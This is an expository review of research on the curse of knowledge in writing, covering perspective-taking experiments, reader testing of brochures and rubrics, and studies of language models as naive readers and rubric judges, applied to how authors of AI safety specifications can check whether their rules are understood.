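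The evidence on rewards is mixed. Tullis and Feder report that in Kennedy's (1995) study of accounting decisions, rewards and punishments for ignoring private knowledge did not reduce the bias. In Epley and colleagues' cola experiment, however, a prize brought estimates closer to the truth. Perhaps rewards mainly make people try harder, which helps only when further thought can improve the estimate. A student who has just tasted two colas can think again about how similar they would seem without labels, but an author rereading her own rule may have nothing comparable to go on. Recalling their early attempts did not help Hinds's experts.

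### Why less bias can mean less accuracy

Suppose an author has to predict how naive readers will rate the harmfulness of three replies on a scale from 0 to 10. Her own ratings are 8, 6 and 3, and at first she predicts that readers will give the same ones. Then she imagines being a reader and decides that readers are probably less worried about the first two replies and more worried about the third, so she changes her predictions to 5, 4 and 5. The table shows how far off she is, on average, with two groups of readers.

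| Readers | Their ratings | Error of first prediction | Error of second prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much like the author | 7, 6, 4 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Unlike the author | 4, 3, 6 | 3.3 | 1.0 |

Her second prediction lies 2.3 points from her own ratings on average, so it is less egocentric whoever the readers are. But it is more accurate only if the readers differ from her in the way she imagined. If they are much like her, her own ratings were a good clue to theirs, and she has moved away from that clue.

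Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, cite a 1987 experiment in which married couples would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had given their own. To find out whether a remedy improves accuracy, researchers therefore have to compare people's predictions with what the other person actually thinks. Eyal and colleagues point out that few experiments on perspective-taking had done this.

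### Twenty-five experiments on perspective-taking

Most people expect perspective-taking to improve accuracy. Eyal and colleagues described one of eight tests to each of 336 people online. About 68% predicted that participants who tried to take the other person's perspective would be more accurate than participants with no special instructions. The rest split almost evenly between predicting lower accuracy and no difference.

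In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers by naming the emotion in a photographed face or posture, choosing the word that best described a pair of eyes, or deciding whether a smile was genuine or an answer was a lie. Those told to take the stranger's perspective apparently tried, since they took longer and found the task harder, but they were slightly less accurate. In the first experiment, they identified 17.9 of 24 faces correctly, compared with 19.1 for the control group. Results varied between experiments. The perspective-takers did significantly worse in one test with fake smiles and significantly better when it was repeated.

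A photograph of a stranger provides little basis for imagining their perspective, so participants in the next nine experiments predicted the views of someone they had at least talked to, in several cases a romantic partner. They guessed how much the other person would like certain films, jokes or activities, or whether the person would agree with statements such as "I have somewhat old-fashioned tastes and habits". On average, the perspective-takers' guesses were further from the truth than the control group's, though both groups got about as many exactly right.

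Over all 25 experiments, perspective-taking lowered accuracy by 0.23 standard deviations. This means a randomly chosen perspective-taker would be more accurate than a randomly chosen member of a control group about 44% of the time. The effect was small and few of the individual experiments showed it clearly, so Eyal and colleagues don't conclude that perspective-taking reliably reduces accuracy. But they searched extensively for the benefit that most people expect and did not find it.

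Perspective-taking slightly lowered people's confidence overall, though it occasionally raised it, which would be a problem if accuracy also fell. Confidence fell when people judged strangers and rose slightly, by an amount that chance could explain, when they judged people they had met.

The instruction made some judgments less egocentric. In all four experiments that included the story of Vicki and the violin, people who tried to take Vicki's perspective gave a lower chance that she would look in the red box. In one, the average fell from 27% to 20%. Reducing the bias automatically improves the estimate in this story, because Vicki can't know that the violin is in the red box.

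Perspective-taking did not reliably help people predict their real partners' opinions. In one experiment, couples predicted each other's views on 21 statements. Without instructions, people's predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with their own opinions. Telling them to take their partner's perspective cut this to 0.37, but the correlation with the partner's actual opinions hardly changed (0.48 without the instruction and 0.46 with it). The instruction raised the number of exact matches from 4.9 to 6.0, but lowered it slightly when the researchers repeated the test with other couples.

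Eyal and colleagues also tried the opposite instruction, telling people to assume that the other person saw everything exactly as they themselves did. This made predictions much more egocentric but not significantly less accurate.

### Asking instead of imagining

The last experiment compared perspective-taking with perspective-getting. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements. These couples didn't use the scale when they talked, so the predictors still had to turn the answers into numbers.

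| What the predictor did first | Average error | Exact matches out of 20 | Matches the predictor expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 1.46 points | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Wrote about the partner's day | 1.71 points | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half of the statements (two groups) | 1.15–1.21 points | 6.4–7.4 | 13.5–14.5 |
| Asked about all of the statements | 0.88 points | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking worked, as one would expect, and Eyal and colleagues compare it to students asking a teacher for the answers before an exam. More surprisingly, the people who had asked barely noticed their advantage. They expected only about two more matches than the control group did, and confidence did not differ significantly between the groups overall. An author probably can't tell from how sure she feels whether she has learned something about her readers or only imagined it.

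People who asked about half of the statements improved only on that half. Eyal and colleagues used statements that earlier researchers had chosen to be unrelated, so one answer revealed little about the others. Rules in a specification are often related, though. If readers take "harm" to exclude humiliation in one rule, they will probably do the same in another, so an author could learn about several rules by asking about one.

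None of the 25 experiments asked writers to predict how someone else would understand their text. The results apply to specifications only if predicting a reader's interpretation is like predicting a spouse's opinion, which seems plausible but is not certain.

### Thinking about the person who receives the message

*Taking Perspective in Communication* (Damen, 2020) used a task closer to reading a rule. In one experiment, 229 employees of a Dutch bank read about Tom, who eats at a restaurant that his colleague June recommended. The next morning he e-mails her that it was "marvelous, just marvelous". Some employees knew that Tom's dinner had been good and others that it had been bad, but June had no way of knowing which. Each employee also read a second story about Tom and June, in which his experience was the opposite.

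The employees rated messages from 1 (very sincere) to 7 (very sarcastic). Their average rating of Tom's intention was 5.33 after a bad experience and 1.75 after a good one, a difference of 3.58 points. Their average estimates of how June would take the message were 3.07 and 2.11. June knew nothing about the experience, so these two estimates should have been equal, but the employees' private knowledge moved them 0.96 points apart. Dividing 0.96 by 3.58 gives a w of about 0.27 on Camerer and colleagues' formula, if we treat the rating scale as an ordinary measure.

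About half of the employees first did an exercise to make them think about June. They read that she was an adventurous mountain climber who loved animals, then answered four questions about what she would choose, such as a skydiving workshop or a visit to a brewery. They got three of the four right on average, so most had paid attention. The exercise was meant to reduce the influence of private knowledge, but that knowledge shifted their estimates by 1.03 points, compared with 0.89 points for the employees who didn't do the exercise. The difference was not significant.

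The exercise may have failed because it was about June's tastes, but the employees needed to think about what she knew. Product teams sometimes write similar sketches of an imaginary user, with a name, a job and some hobbies. Such a sketch could make a specification's reader vivid to its author without reminding her that the reader has never seen the earlier drafts. However, in a second experiment Damen repeatedly told people to keep track of what a character knew, and according to Tullis and Feder's summary, this did not reduce the bias either.

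In *Lifting the Curse of Knowing*, another experiment with readers of stories, readers who received feedback about what the characters knew later judged characters more accurately. In the earnings experiment, by contrast, students who saw the right answer after every guess stayed as biased as before. The results may differ because the students learned only how far off they had been, while the readers learned what the other person did and didn't know. For a specification author, the equivalent of the readers' feedback would be a grader's explanation of how it had understood a rule, rather than just the number of graders who got it wrong.

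### Why people prefer to imagine

Authors may not ask without encouragement, even if asking works well. In *The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting* (2021), Damen and colleagues tested how often people ask. In their first study, 46 students predicted how happy a partner would be with various divisions of money between the two of them. The students knew they could message the partner at any time through a chat window that filled half of the screen, but only 12 asked anything about the partner's feelings. Those 12 predicted no better than the others, perhaps because they asked so little, or because most people feel much the same about getting less money than someone else.

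In the second study, students predicted what prices a partner named Kim would guess for ten products. Some saw the real prices, with a reminder above each product that Kim did not know them. Of the 66 students who were free to chat, 15 asked about every product and 25 asked about one or none. Those who had seen the real prices asked no more often than the rest, even though they had good reason to realise that Kim's view differed from theirs.

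Students who could ask questions by chat predicted more accurately, with an average error of 29 euros compared with 37 euros for those who couldn't. But knowing the real prices also improved predictions, presumably because Kim's guesses were somewhat related to those prices. Private knowledge can be a useful clue as well as a source of bias, so an author who tried to ignore everything she knows about a rule could predict worse.

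The third study involved 160 pairs of friends on video calls. One friend predicted the other's views on 21 statements. Half of the pairs first had five minutes to talk alone, but were not told to ask about anything in particular. Predictors in these pairs asked about fewer than nine of the statements on average, and 30% asked about none. Those who asked more predicted more accurately, with a correlation of 0.70.

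The researchers had told half of these predictors that asking is the most effective method. Those who were told this asked about an average of 10.3 statements, compared with 7.2 for the others. The result is better described as inconclusive, since the plausible range runs from almost no effect to about six more statements. The researchers treat it as a failure because the difference was not statistically significant.

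Recordings of the calls suggest why people held back from asking questions. One predictor thought that asking every question would be "a little bit stupid", and another said they could predict the rest "pretty well". A third read out a statement and began to answer it for the friend, who offered to answer it themselves. "I think you would agree," the predictor replied, and moved on. The researchers compare this to buying a present without asking what the other person wants, which can seem more thoughtful than asking. They did not ask people for their reasons, and some may have thought that asking was against the spirit of the game.

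A specification author is unlikely to think of asking readers as cheating, but confidence may still discourage her from asking. Predictors who expected to do well asked about fewer statements, although their confidence had no relation to their accuracy. If authors behave in the same way, they will do the least testing on the rules they feel surest about.

### Rereading a rule in the wrong sense

After three studies measuring how well tone comes across in e-mail, Kruger and colleagues ran two that changed how senders experienced their own messages. In Study 4, senders read their messages aloud before predicting whether readers would recognise the tone. Some used the tone they intended, while others had to use the opposite one, such as reading a sarcastic message seriously. Those who used the opposite tone were less overconfident.

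In Study 5, some senders watched a performance of the jokes before sending them, while others only read them. Readers received only the text. Senders who had watched the performance expected readers to find the jokes funnier. In both studies, the senders' own experience of the words affected how they expected readers to respond to the text alone.

The opposite-tone reading in Study 4 is one of the few remedies in this research that reduced the bias and that a writer can use alone. It may work where a warning doesn't because the writer experiences another reading instead of being told that one exists. But senders' lower expectations don't show that they got better at telling which messages would be misunderstood, so the result is direct evidence of less bias and only indirect evidence of greater accuracy.

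An author could do the same with a rule such as "do not give detailed instructions for making weapons", stressing a different word each time. The rule seems to allow a rough outline if she stresses "detailed", and detailed instructions for making the parts if she stresses "weapons". She may have meant to forbid both, but she might not notice either gap while reading the rule as she meant it.

Reading a rule the wrong way would be harder for its author than it was for the e-mail senders, because they knew exactly what the wrong reading was and she has to find it. She can do this fairly mechanically for some kinds of ambiguity, by moving the stress, attaching a phrase to a different noun or changing what "only" applies to. But she probably won't find a misreading that depends on a case she has never considered, or on a technical term whose ordinary meaning she has stopped noticing. A list of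 past misreadings would help. If readers of an earlier rule assumed that "users" did not include developers, she can read each new rule that way too.

The method could also lead authors to doubt rules that nearly everyone understands, since almost any sentence has a perverse reading if they look for one. To check for this, an experiment could have some authors reread their rules in the intended sense and others in an unintended one, then compare both groups' predictions with naive readers' verdicts on each rule. If the method only makes authors more pessimistic, they will lower their estimates for clear and unclear rules alike.

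### When author and reader see things differently

Perspective-taking has a better record when people's views clearly diverge, as with buyers and sellers or Republicans and Democrats. In such cases, moving away from one's own view usually improves a prediction. Eyal and colleagues compare this to someone who tends to choose tails when betting on a two-headed coin. That person will win more bets by choosing tails less often, even without learning anything about the coin.

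That kind of improvement could still be useful. If specification authors overestimate their clarity as other writers do, they know to lower their estimates. Suppose an author expects 85% of readers to understand a rule and only 75% do. Lowering her estimate by less than 20 points will make it more accurate, and lowering it by more than that will make it less accurate. In general, a reduction helps if it is less than twice the clarity gap. If a rule has no gap, any reduction makes the estimate worse. Lowering every estimate by the same amount also doesn't help her decide which rules to rewrite.

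A better defence of perspective-taking is that it can remind people of things they already know. The control groups in Eyal and colleagues' experiments had to predict another person's view, so they were already thinking about that person. An author drafting a rule may not think about a reader at all. Eyal and colleagues accept that perspective-taking might lead a politician to consider what she already knows about citizens' opinions before she proposes a policy. It might similarly remind an author that the grader will receive one rule without the definitions elsewhere in the document.

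Perspective-taking should therefore help with part of specification writing. Authors and readers have seen different documents and attended different meetings, and an author can list many of these differences accurately without asking anyone. But she can't accurately list differences in interpretation without asking. If she doesn't know whether readers count a humiliating joke as harm, imagining a reader will only give her own guess. Language models may be even harder to imagine accurately, because an author's experience of reading is probably a worse guide to how a model will interpret her rule than to how another person will.

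## Experiments on testing and rewriting a text with readers

Couples in Eyal and colleagues' last experiment predicted each other's views better after a conversation than after trying to imagine each other's perspective. Researchers who study brochures, manuals and medicine leaflets have made a similar comparison between predicting what readers will struggle with and finding out from the readers. These texts resemble a safety specification much more than a tapped song does, because someone wrote them carefully for strangers who would have little other guidance.

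### How well experts predict readers' problems

Menno de Jong and Leo Lentz tested whether professionals could replace test readers. In *Expert judgements versus reader feedback* (1996), they asked 15 technical writers to predict the problems readers would have with a public information brochure, and collected comments from 30 people in its target audience. The writers predicted only a small part of what readers said, added many problems of their own, and rarely agreed with one another. In *The evaluation of text quality* (1997), Lentz and De Jong made the same comparison for a government brochure about alcohol. Their panel included experts on the subject and the audience, but on average the experts predicted less than 15% of readers' problems.

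These figures probably make experts look worse than they are, because some comments come from only one reader and nobody can foresee every individual reaction. In *De voorspellende kracht van het CCC-model*, Elling and Lentz used a stricter list of problems. Their text was a leaflet for cinnarizine, a drug for dizziness and travel sickness, on which 30 people had already commented. They kept 28 problems, of which a comprehension test had confirmed 17 and at least six readers had raised the other 11. They then asked 32 advanced students of communication to predict readers' problems, with a prize for the best predictor and a penalty for each wrong prediction.

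Fourteen students worked without guidance and each found an average of 2.2 of the 28 problems. The other 18 had trained with a checklist of 15 aspects of text quality, such as whether a text gives enough information, and found an average of 2.1. In both groups, only about a fifth of a typical student's predictions matched any of the 28 problems.

Pooling the predictions helped. The 14 unguided students found 16 of the 28 problems between them, and the 18 with the checklist found 20. If each student had found a random 8% of the problems, groups of these sizes would have found about 19 and 22, so extra reviewers seem to have helped mainly because different people happened to notice different things. But the unguided students listed 102 different problems, so an author who received their list would have had to pick out the 16 confirmed ones. Some of the other 86 may have been real, but specialists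 who rated a sample of the unmatched problems from both groups gave them average scores of only 4.1 to 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 10.

Elling and Lentz also cite studies in which experts seemed to predict between 63% and 100% of readers' problems. They attribute the difference partly to method. One of these studies reported what a whole panel had found, which is always more than a single expert finds. It also counted a prediction as correct if the expert had underlined the right passage, even for the wrong reason. That standard is too generous for a specification, because an author who misdiagnoses a problem will probably rewrite the wrong words.

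The studies show how hard it is to predict which passages will cause readers problems, even for experts with a checklist and a prize to win. They don't measure a clarity gap, because none of these experts had written the text they were judging, and readers' problems included things they disliked or didn't believe as well as things they misunderstood.

### Writers who studied readers' thoughts

The rhetoric researcher Karen Schriver noticed that writers who had spent years watching people use documents seemed to plan texts better than writers who had spent years editing them. *What Can Document Designers Learn from Usability Testing?* (Schriver, 1994) describes an experiment on whether this skill can be taught, with 117 university students in ten professional writing classes.

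In five of the classes, students worked through ten confusing texts about a university's computer system. For each text, they first marked whatever they thought would confuse a beginner and wrote down why. Then they read a transcript of a beginner thinking aloud while trying to understand the same text, and added the problems they had missed. One text mentioned commands to "fill text", and the reader said, "I don't know what it means to fill text." The teachers did not discuss the exercises or tell the students how well they were doing. The other five classes learned to think about readers through role play, criticism of each other's papers and detailed comments from teachers.

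Before and after this teaching, everyone predicted what first-year students would find hard in short magazine articles about science. Schriver checked the predictions against what 30 first-year students had said while thinking aloud as they read the articles. A problem counted if at least three of them had it. In the classes that used transcripts, the average number of correct predictions rose from 3.25 to 5.25. In the other classes, it fell from 3.04 to 2.46, which could be due to chance.

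The students who had used transcripts predicted more problems per article (7.4, up from 4.7), but anyone can do that by objecting to everything. Schriver therefore also compared their correct predictions with their false alarms, using the signal detection method described earlier for refusals, and found that they had become better at telling confusing passages from clear ones.

Nearly all the extra predictions were about something missing from the article, such as an example or a link between two ideas. Predictions of this kind rose from 0.84 to 3.76 per article, while predictions about words on the page hardly changed (3.84 to 3.61). This is encouraging for specification authors, who have trouble noticing missing information because they already know it.

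Familiarity with the task may explain part of the gain in the transcript classes, because the students had practised marking up texts ten times and the test asked them to do the same thing. They also judged magazine articles that other people had written, on subjects they knew little about. Schriver did not test whether they became better at judging their own writing, where they would have had to set aside knowledge that their readers lacked.

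Still, what they learned from computer manuals carried over to science articles. Feedback in the earnings experiment achieved less, perhaps because it showed only that a prediction was wrong, while a transcript shows what the reader thought.

### Definitions where readers need them

Authors often respond to a misreading by adding a definition, and its placement affects how readers interpret the term. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments, gives fixed meanings to words such as "likely" and "very likely". A table in its 2007 report defined "very likely" as a probability above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked members of the public what probabilities these words conveyed in sentences from the report. Participants' answers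 often differed from the official meanings, even when they had the table in front of them. Their answers were closer when the numbers appeared next to the words in the sentence. A later study by Budescu and colleagues found the same advantage across 24 countries.

The author of a specification knows that the glossary defines "minor", so she reads the word with that definition in mind. A reader may not look it up, and a grader that receives only one rule cannot. Writing "a minor (anyone under 18)" adds three words and removes the problem. But few important words in a specification can be defined by a number. For "harm" or "deceptive", the closest the author can come is to specify briefly, in the rule itself, whether the word covers the case readers are most likely to disagree about.

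### A naive-reader test for one rule

An author can combine these methods to test a single rule. Suppose she has written "Do not help a user monitor another adult without that person's consent." She picks several borderline cases and writes down the verdict she intends for each, her reason, and how many readers she expects to reach that verdict. She then gives 22 outsiders exactly the text the grader will have, and each of them judges every case without consulting the others. The table shows invented results.

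| Case | Intended verdict | Author expects | Readers who reach it | Clarity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a husband's private messages | Refuse | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 | 0 points |
| Logging activity on company laptops, as staff contracts allow | Help | 20 of 22 | 17 of 22 | 14 points |
| Working out from public posts where an ex-girlfriend now lives | Refuse | 20 of 22 | 12 of 22 | 36 points |
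| Tracking the phone of a father with dementia | Help | 18 of 22 | 9 of 22 | 41 points |

The author includes the easy case of the husband's messages to check that readers are paying attention. The readers' reasons explain the two large gaps, so she now knows which two things to add to the rule. Many don't think that looking at public posts is "monitoring". Others apply the consent requirement literally to a man who can no longer consent, while the author had assumed that his family could decide for him.

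An expert testing her specification will learn most if readers say what they are thinking as they read. *Reading aloud and the delay of feedback* compares three ways of collecting readers' reactions and reports that thinking aloud revealed comprehension problems best. People who gave feedback later seem to have noticed fewer problems.

The number of readers depends on how rare a misreading the author wants to catch. If 10% of readers make a particular mistake, the chance that none of 22 independent readers makes it is 0.9²², or about 10%. The chance that it appears at least once is therefore:

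1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90

A test needs 11 readers to have a 90% chance of catching a mistake that 20% of people make, 45 readers if 5% make it, and 230 if 1% do.

Seeing a misreading once is much easier than measuring how common it is. In the laptop case, 17 of 22 readers gave the intended verdict, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 92%. The author expected 91%, so the 14-point gap may be due to chance. In the dementia case, the plausible range is 21% to 64%, well below the 82% she expected. A small test can expose a serious misunderstanding, but it can't show whether an author is slightly overconfident.

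When a reader's verdict differs from the intended one, the author should first consider whether her rule supports both verdicts. OpenAI's procedure for sorting such mismatches does not include this possibility. After rewriting the rule, she needs new readers, because the old ones have learned what she meant. She also needs new cases, because the rewritten rule may work only for the ones already tested, such as those about dementia and public posts.

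The test can reveal a misreading only in the cases it includes, and the author will tend to choose cases she has already thought about. Asking each reader to suggest a case where the rule seems unclear would help to cover cases she missed.

### Language models as stand-ins for newcomers

Models are quicker and cheaper test readers than strangers, but running one model 22 times doesn't produce 22 independent readers. Telling the model too much is also a problem. If the author pastes in a draft rule with her notes on why she wrote it, and asks how a newcomer would interpret the rule, the model has to predict the reading of someone who has never seen the notes.

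In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Xiao Zhang (2026) tested whether models can act as if they lack information that they have. In one scene, a character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse. When a companion asks what they said, the character shouldn't be able to answer, even though the model playing the character can read the Spanish. Every scene had a twin with a different hidden fact. To correct for guessing, Zhang took the share of replies that mentioned the scene's own fact and subtracted the share that mentioned the twin's fact, which the model could only have guessed.

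Eleven open-weight models, whose parameters are public, revealed speech that their characters couldn't understand at 67 percentage points above the guessing rate, and speech that the characters couldn't hear at 72 points above it. One character, for example, claimed not to understand a word and then mentioned the parking lot from the speech. Yet when Zhang asked the models separately whether the character understood the speech, ten of the 11 were right in at least 87% of scenes.

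Proprietary models did much better. Five of the six, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, stayed within 9 points of the guessing rate in the main tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points when the scene only listed the languages its character spoke, but dropped to 3 with more reasoning. But a model that did well in one format could do worse in another. When Zhang changed the instructions, character description, layout and question together, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 21 points on scenes about inaudible speech.

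Telling models to stick to what the character could perceive lowered the leak by about 20 points, from a starting level above 80. The reliable fix was to remove the hidden content from the input and leave only what the character could observe, such as the fact that someone had spoken. This cut the average leak in the open-weight models from 61 points to zero, and characters could still report everything they were allowed to know.

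An author can easily do the same by starting a new conversation and giving the model only the rule and a case. This may not be enough for a published specification, because the model could have learned the rule's history in training.

Role play is also an imperfect comparison, because a character who mentions a mirror has obviously leaked something, whereas an author's notes could bias a model's interpretation without any visible sign. Zhang's twin scenes suggest a way to check for this. The author could write two sets of notes that give her rule opposite meanings, much as Keysar and Bly taught people opposite meanings for an old idiom, and show each set to a separate copy of the model. If the reading predicted for a newcomer changes with the notes, the model isn't really predicting how a newcomer would read the rule.

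### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

Models that receive only the rule can still disagree about it, and those disagreements could show an author what to rewrite. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, October 2026) tested a fully automatic version of this idea. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split existing rubrics into 75 clauses, but kept the official criteria for medical conversations as they were. Five judges (three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) then applied each clause to sample items. After seeing the disputed items and the judges' reasons, the editor rewrote 23 clauses, the ones the judges disagreed about most within each rubric. Where possible, it added examples that all five judges had passed or all five had failed.

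As a control, Han and Kim had the same editor rewrite 23 other clauses in the same way, because almost any edit might make judges agree more, if only by adding examples. They fixed their predictions and tests in advance and used human ratings only to evaluate the results.

The table shows the main results. Alpha measures agreement among judges and, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The measure of agreement with people varies by row, so the figures in the last column can't be compared with each other.

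| Material | Judges' agreement, original rubric | Change after rewriting disputed clauses | Difference from rewriting other clauses | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.577 | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| Medical conversations | 0.375 | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| Chatbot conversations | 0.659 | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

On news summaries, the judges clearly agreed more after the editor rewrote the disputed clauses, while rewriting other clauses had almost no effect. This suggests that disagreement helped locate the clauses the judges read differently. But the judges came no closer to the experts who had rated the summaries. That change plausibly lies between −0.037 and +0.021, so a small improvement is possible but a large one is unlikely.

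The other two datasets showed no clear change in either kind of agreement. The fall of 0.023 on medical conversations was not significant after Han and Kim corrected for the number of tests. The medical conversations were a weak test because the editor had rewritten only 5 of 34 criteria, which applied to 15% of the items.

On all three datasets, rewriting the undisputed clauses led to slightly better agreement with people than rewriting the disputed ones, though each difference could be due to chance. If the differences are real, the automatic edits did the most harm where the rubric was most ambiguous.

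Han and Kim's explanation is that the editor could detect that a clause had several readings but had no information about which one the human raters had used. If it picked the wrong one, all five judges would follow it. Similarly, the longer instruction on regulatory text produced new agreement that was often wrong. The editor and three of the judges were also Claude models, which may have favoured wording that Claude models interpret alike. That can't be the whole explanation, because agreement on the news summaries also rose among the three small judges, which came from different companies.

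Unlike this editor, the author of a specification knows which reading she intended. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. An author can write those labels herself. If she asks a model to "make this rule clearer" without supplying labels, the model determines the meaning, and she may conclude from the resulting agreement that the rule now means what she intended.

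Han and Kim also found a wording problem while testing the judges on invented examples. One medical criterion counted as met only if a reply did not ask the user for more information. When the judges read a reply made up entirely of such questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the reply failed, then recorded the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation. Authors could avoid some of these errors by wording each criterion so that "met" always describes something the reply does.

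### Edits that carry the raters' standard

Other experiments have found edits that bring models' scores closer to people's. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) gave models edited rubrics for scoring school essays and responses to instructions, then compared the models' scores with those of people who had used the original rubrics. Examples and added context tended to raise agreement, and more complex rubrics tended to lower it.

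The results depended on the model. For one set of argumentative essays, the researchers added context and three scored examples to rubrics for five traits, including ideas, organisation and word choice. They measured each model's agreement with human graders using Kendall's tau, which compares how two graders order pairs of essays and equals 1 if they order every pair the same way. GPT-4o's agreement rose on all five traits, by 0.05 to 0.11. Llama 3.1's rose on none and fell significantly on three, by 0.02 to 0.04. Both models date from 2024, so an author should test such edits on the model that will do the grading.

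Many examples may also work better than a few. The original rubric for giving these essays a single overall score included at least ten. When Huynh and colleagues cut them to three, GPT-4o's agreement with people fell from 0.437 to 0.387, while Llama's barely changed.

The source of the examples may explain why Huynh and colleagues found gains where Han and Kim didn't. Huynh and colleagues used essays that people had scored as high, medium and low, so each example showed something about the human standard. Han and Kim used items on which the five models already agreed, which could only show the models' standard. This explanation fits the earlier finding that graders placed learners' essays too low, apparently because the rubric didn't tell them what an ordinary essay looked like. But nobody has tested it directly, and the studies also used different models and tasks.

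Han and Kim also cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that concrete examples improved agreement with people, but having a language model elaborate the criteria reduced it. When Han and Kim had an editor rewrite their whole rubric once, they detected no difference, perhaps because they had told the editor not to introduce new ideas.

The most useful examples to add to a specification are probably cases its author has judged herself, particularly those that readers got wrong. Once she adds them, she needs new cases to check whether the new version works.

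### Tools for rubric authors

In *iRULER*, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) built a tool that helps people write rubrics. It scores a draft on whether the criteria suit the task, the levels are distinct and the language is descriptive. Users can ask why the draft received its score and see a version that would score higher.

Thirty-six people each wrote two rubrics, one for social media advertisements and one for student speeches. Those who used iRULER finished with an average score of 86.3 out of 100, compared with 79.7 for those who saw the same scores without explanations and 78.4 for those who received only general comments.

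A language model gave these scores using the same standards the tool had used to coach its users, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. Two English tutors checked the model's essay scores in a related experiment, but nobody checked its rubric scores. More importantly, no readers applied the finished rubrics, so the experiment can't show whether the rubrics conveyed what their authors meant. A rubric can have distinct levels and vivid descriptions and still leave out its author's main assumption.

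iRULER also made people more confident about designing rubrics than either of the other kinds of feedback did. If readers didn't understand the rubrics any better, the extra confidence would widen the clarity gap.

A smaller study of the same tool came closer to testing readers' understanding. Six people wrote rubrics, had the model apply them to a piece of writing, and revised the rubrics when they didn't like the result, going through about two rounds of revision on average. One found that the model was also correcting grammar under a criterion called "Organization", and decided to restrict the criterion to structure. Another said that grading with a new rubric "helps me spot flaws in my rubric right away". The model was acting as a naive reader, but the participants had not written down the scores they expected. When the model misread a criterion in a plausible way, they could easily have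 accepted its score as the one they had intended.
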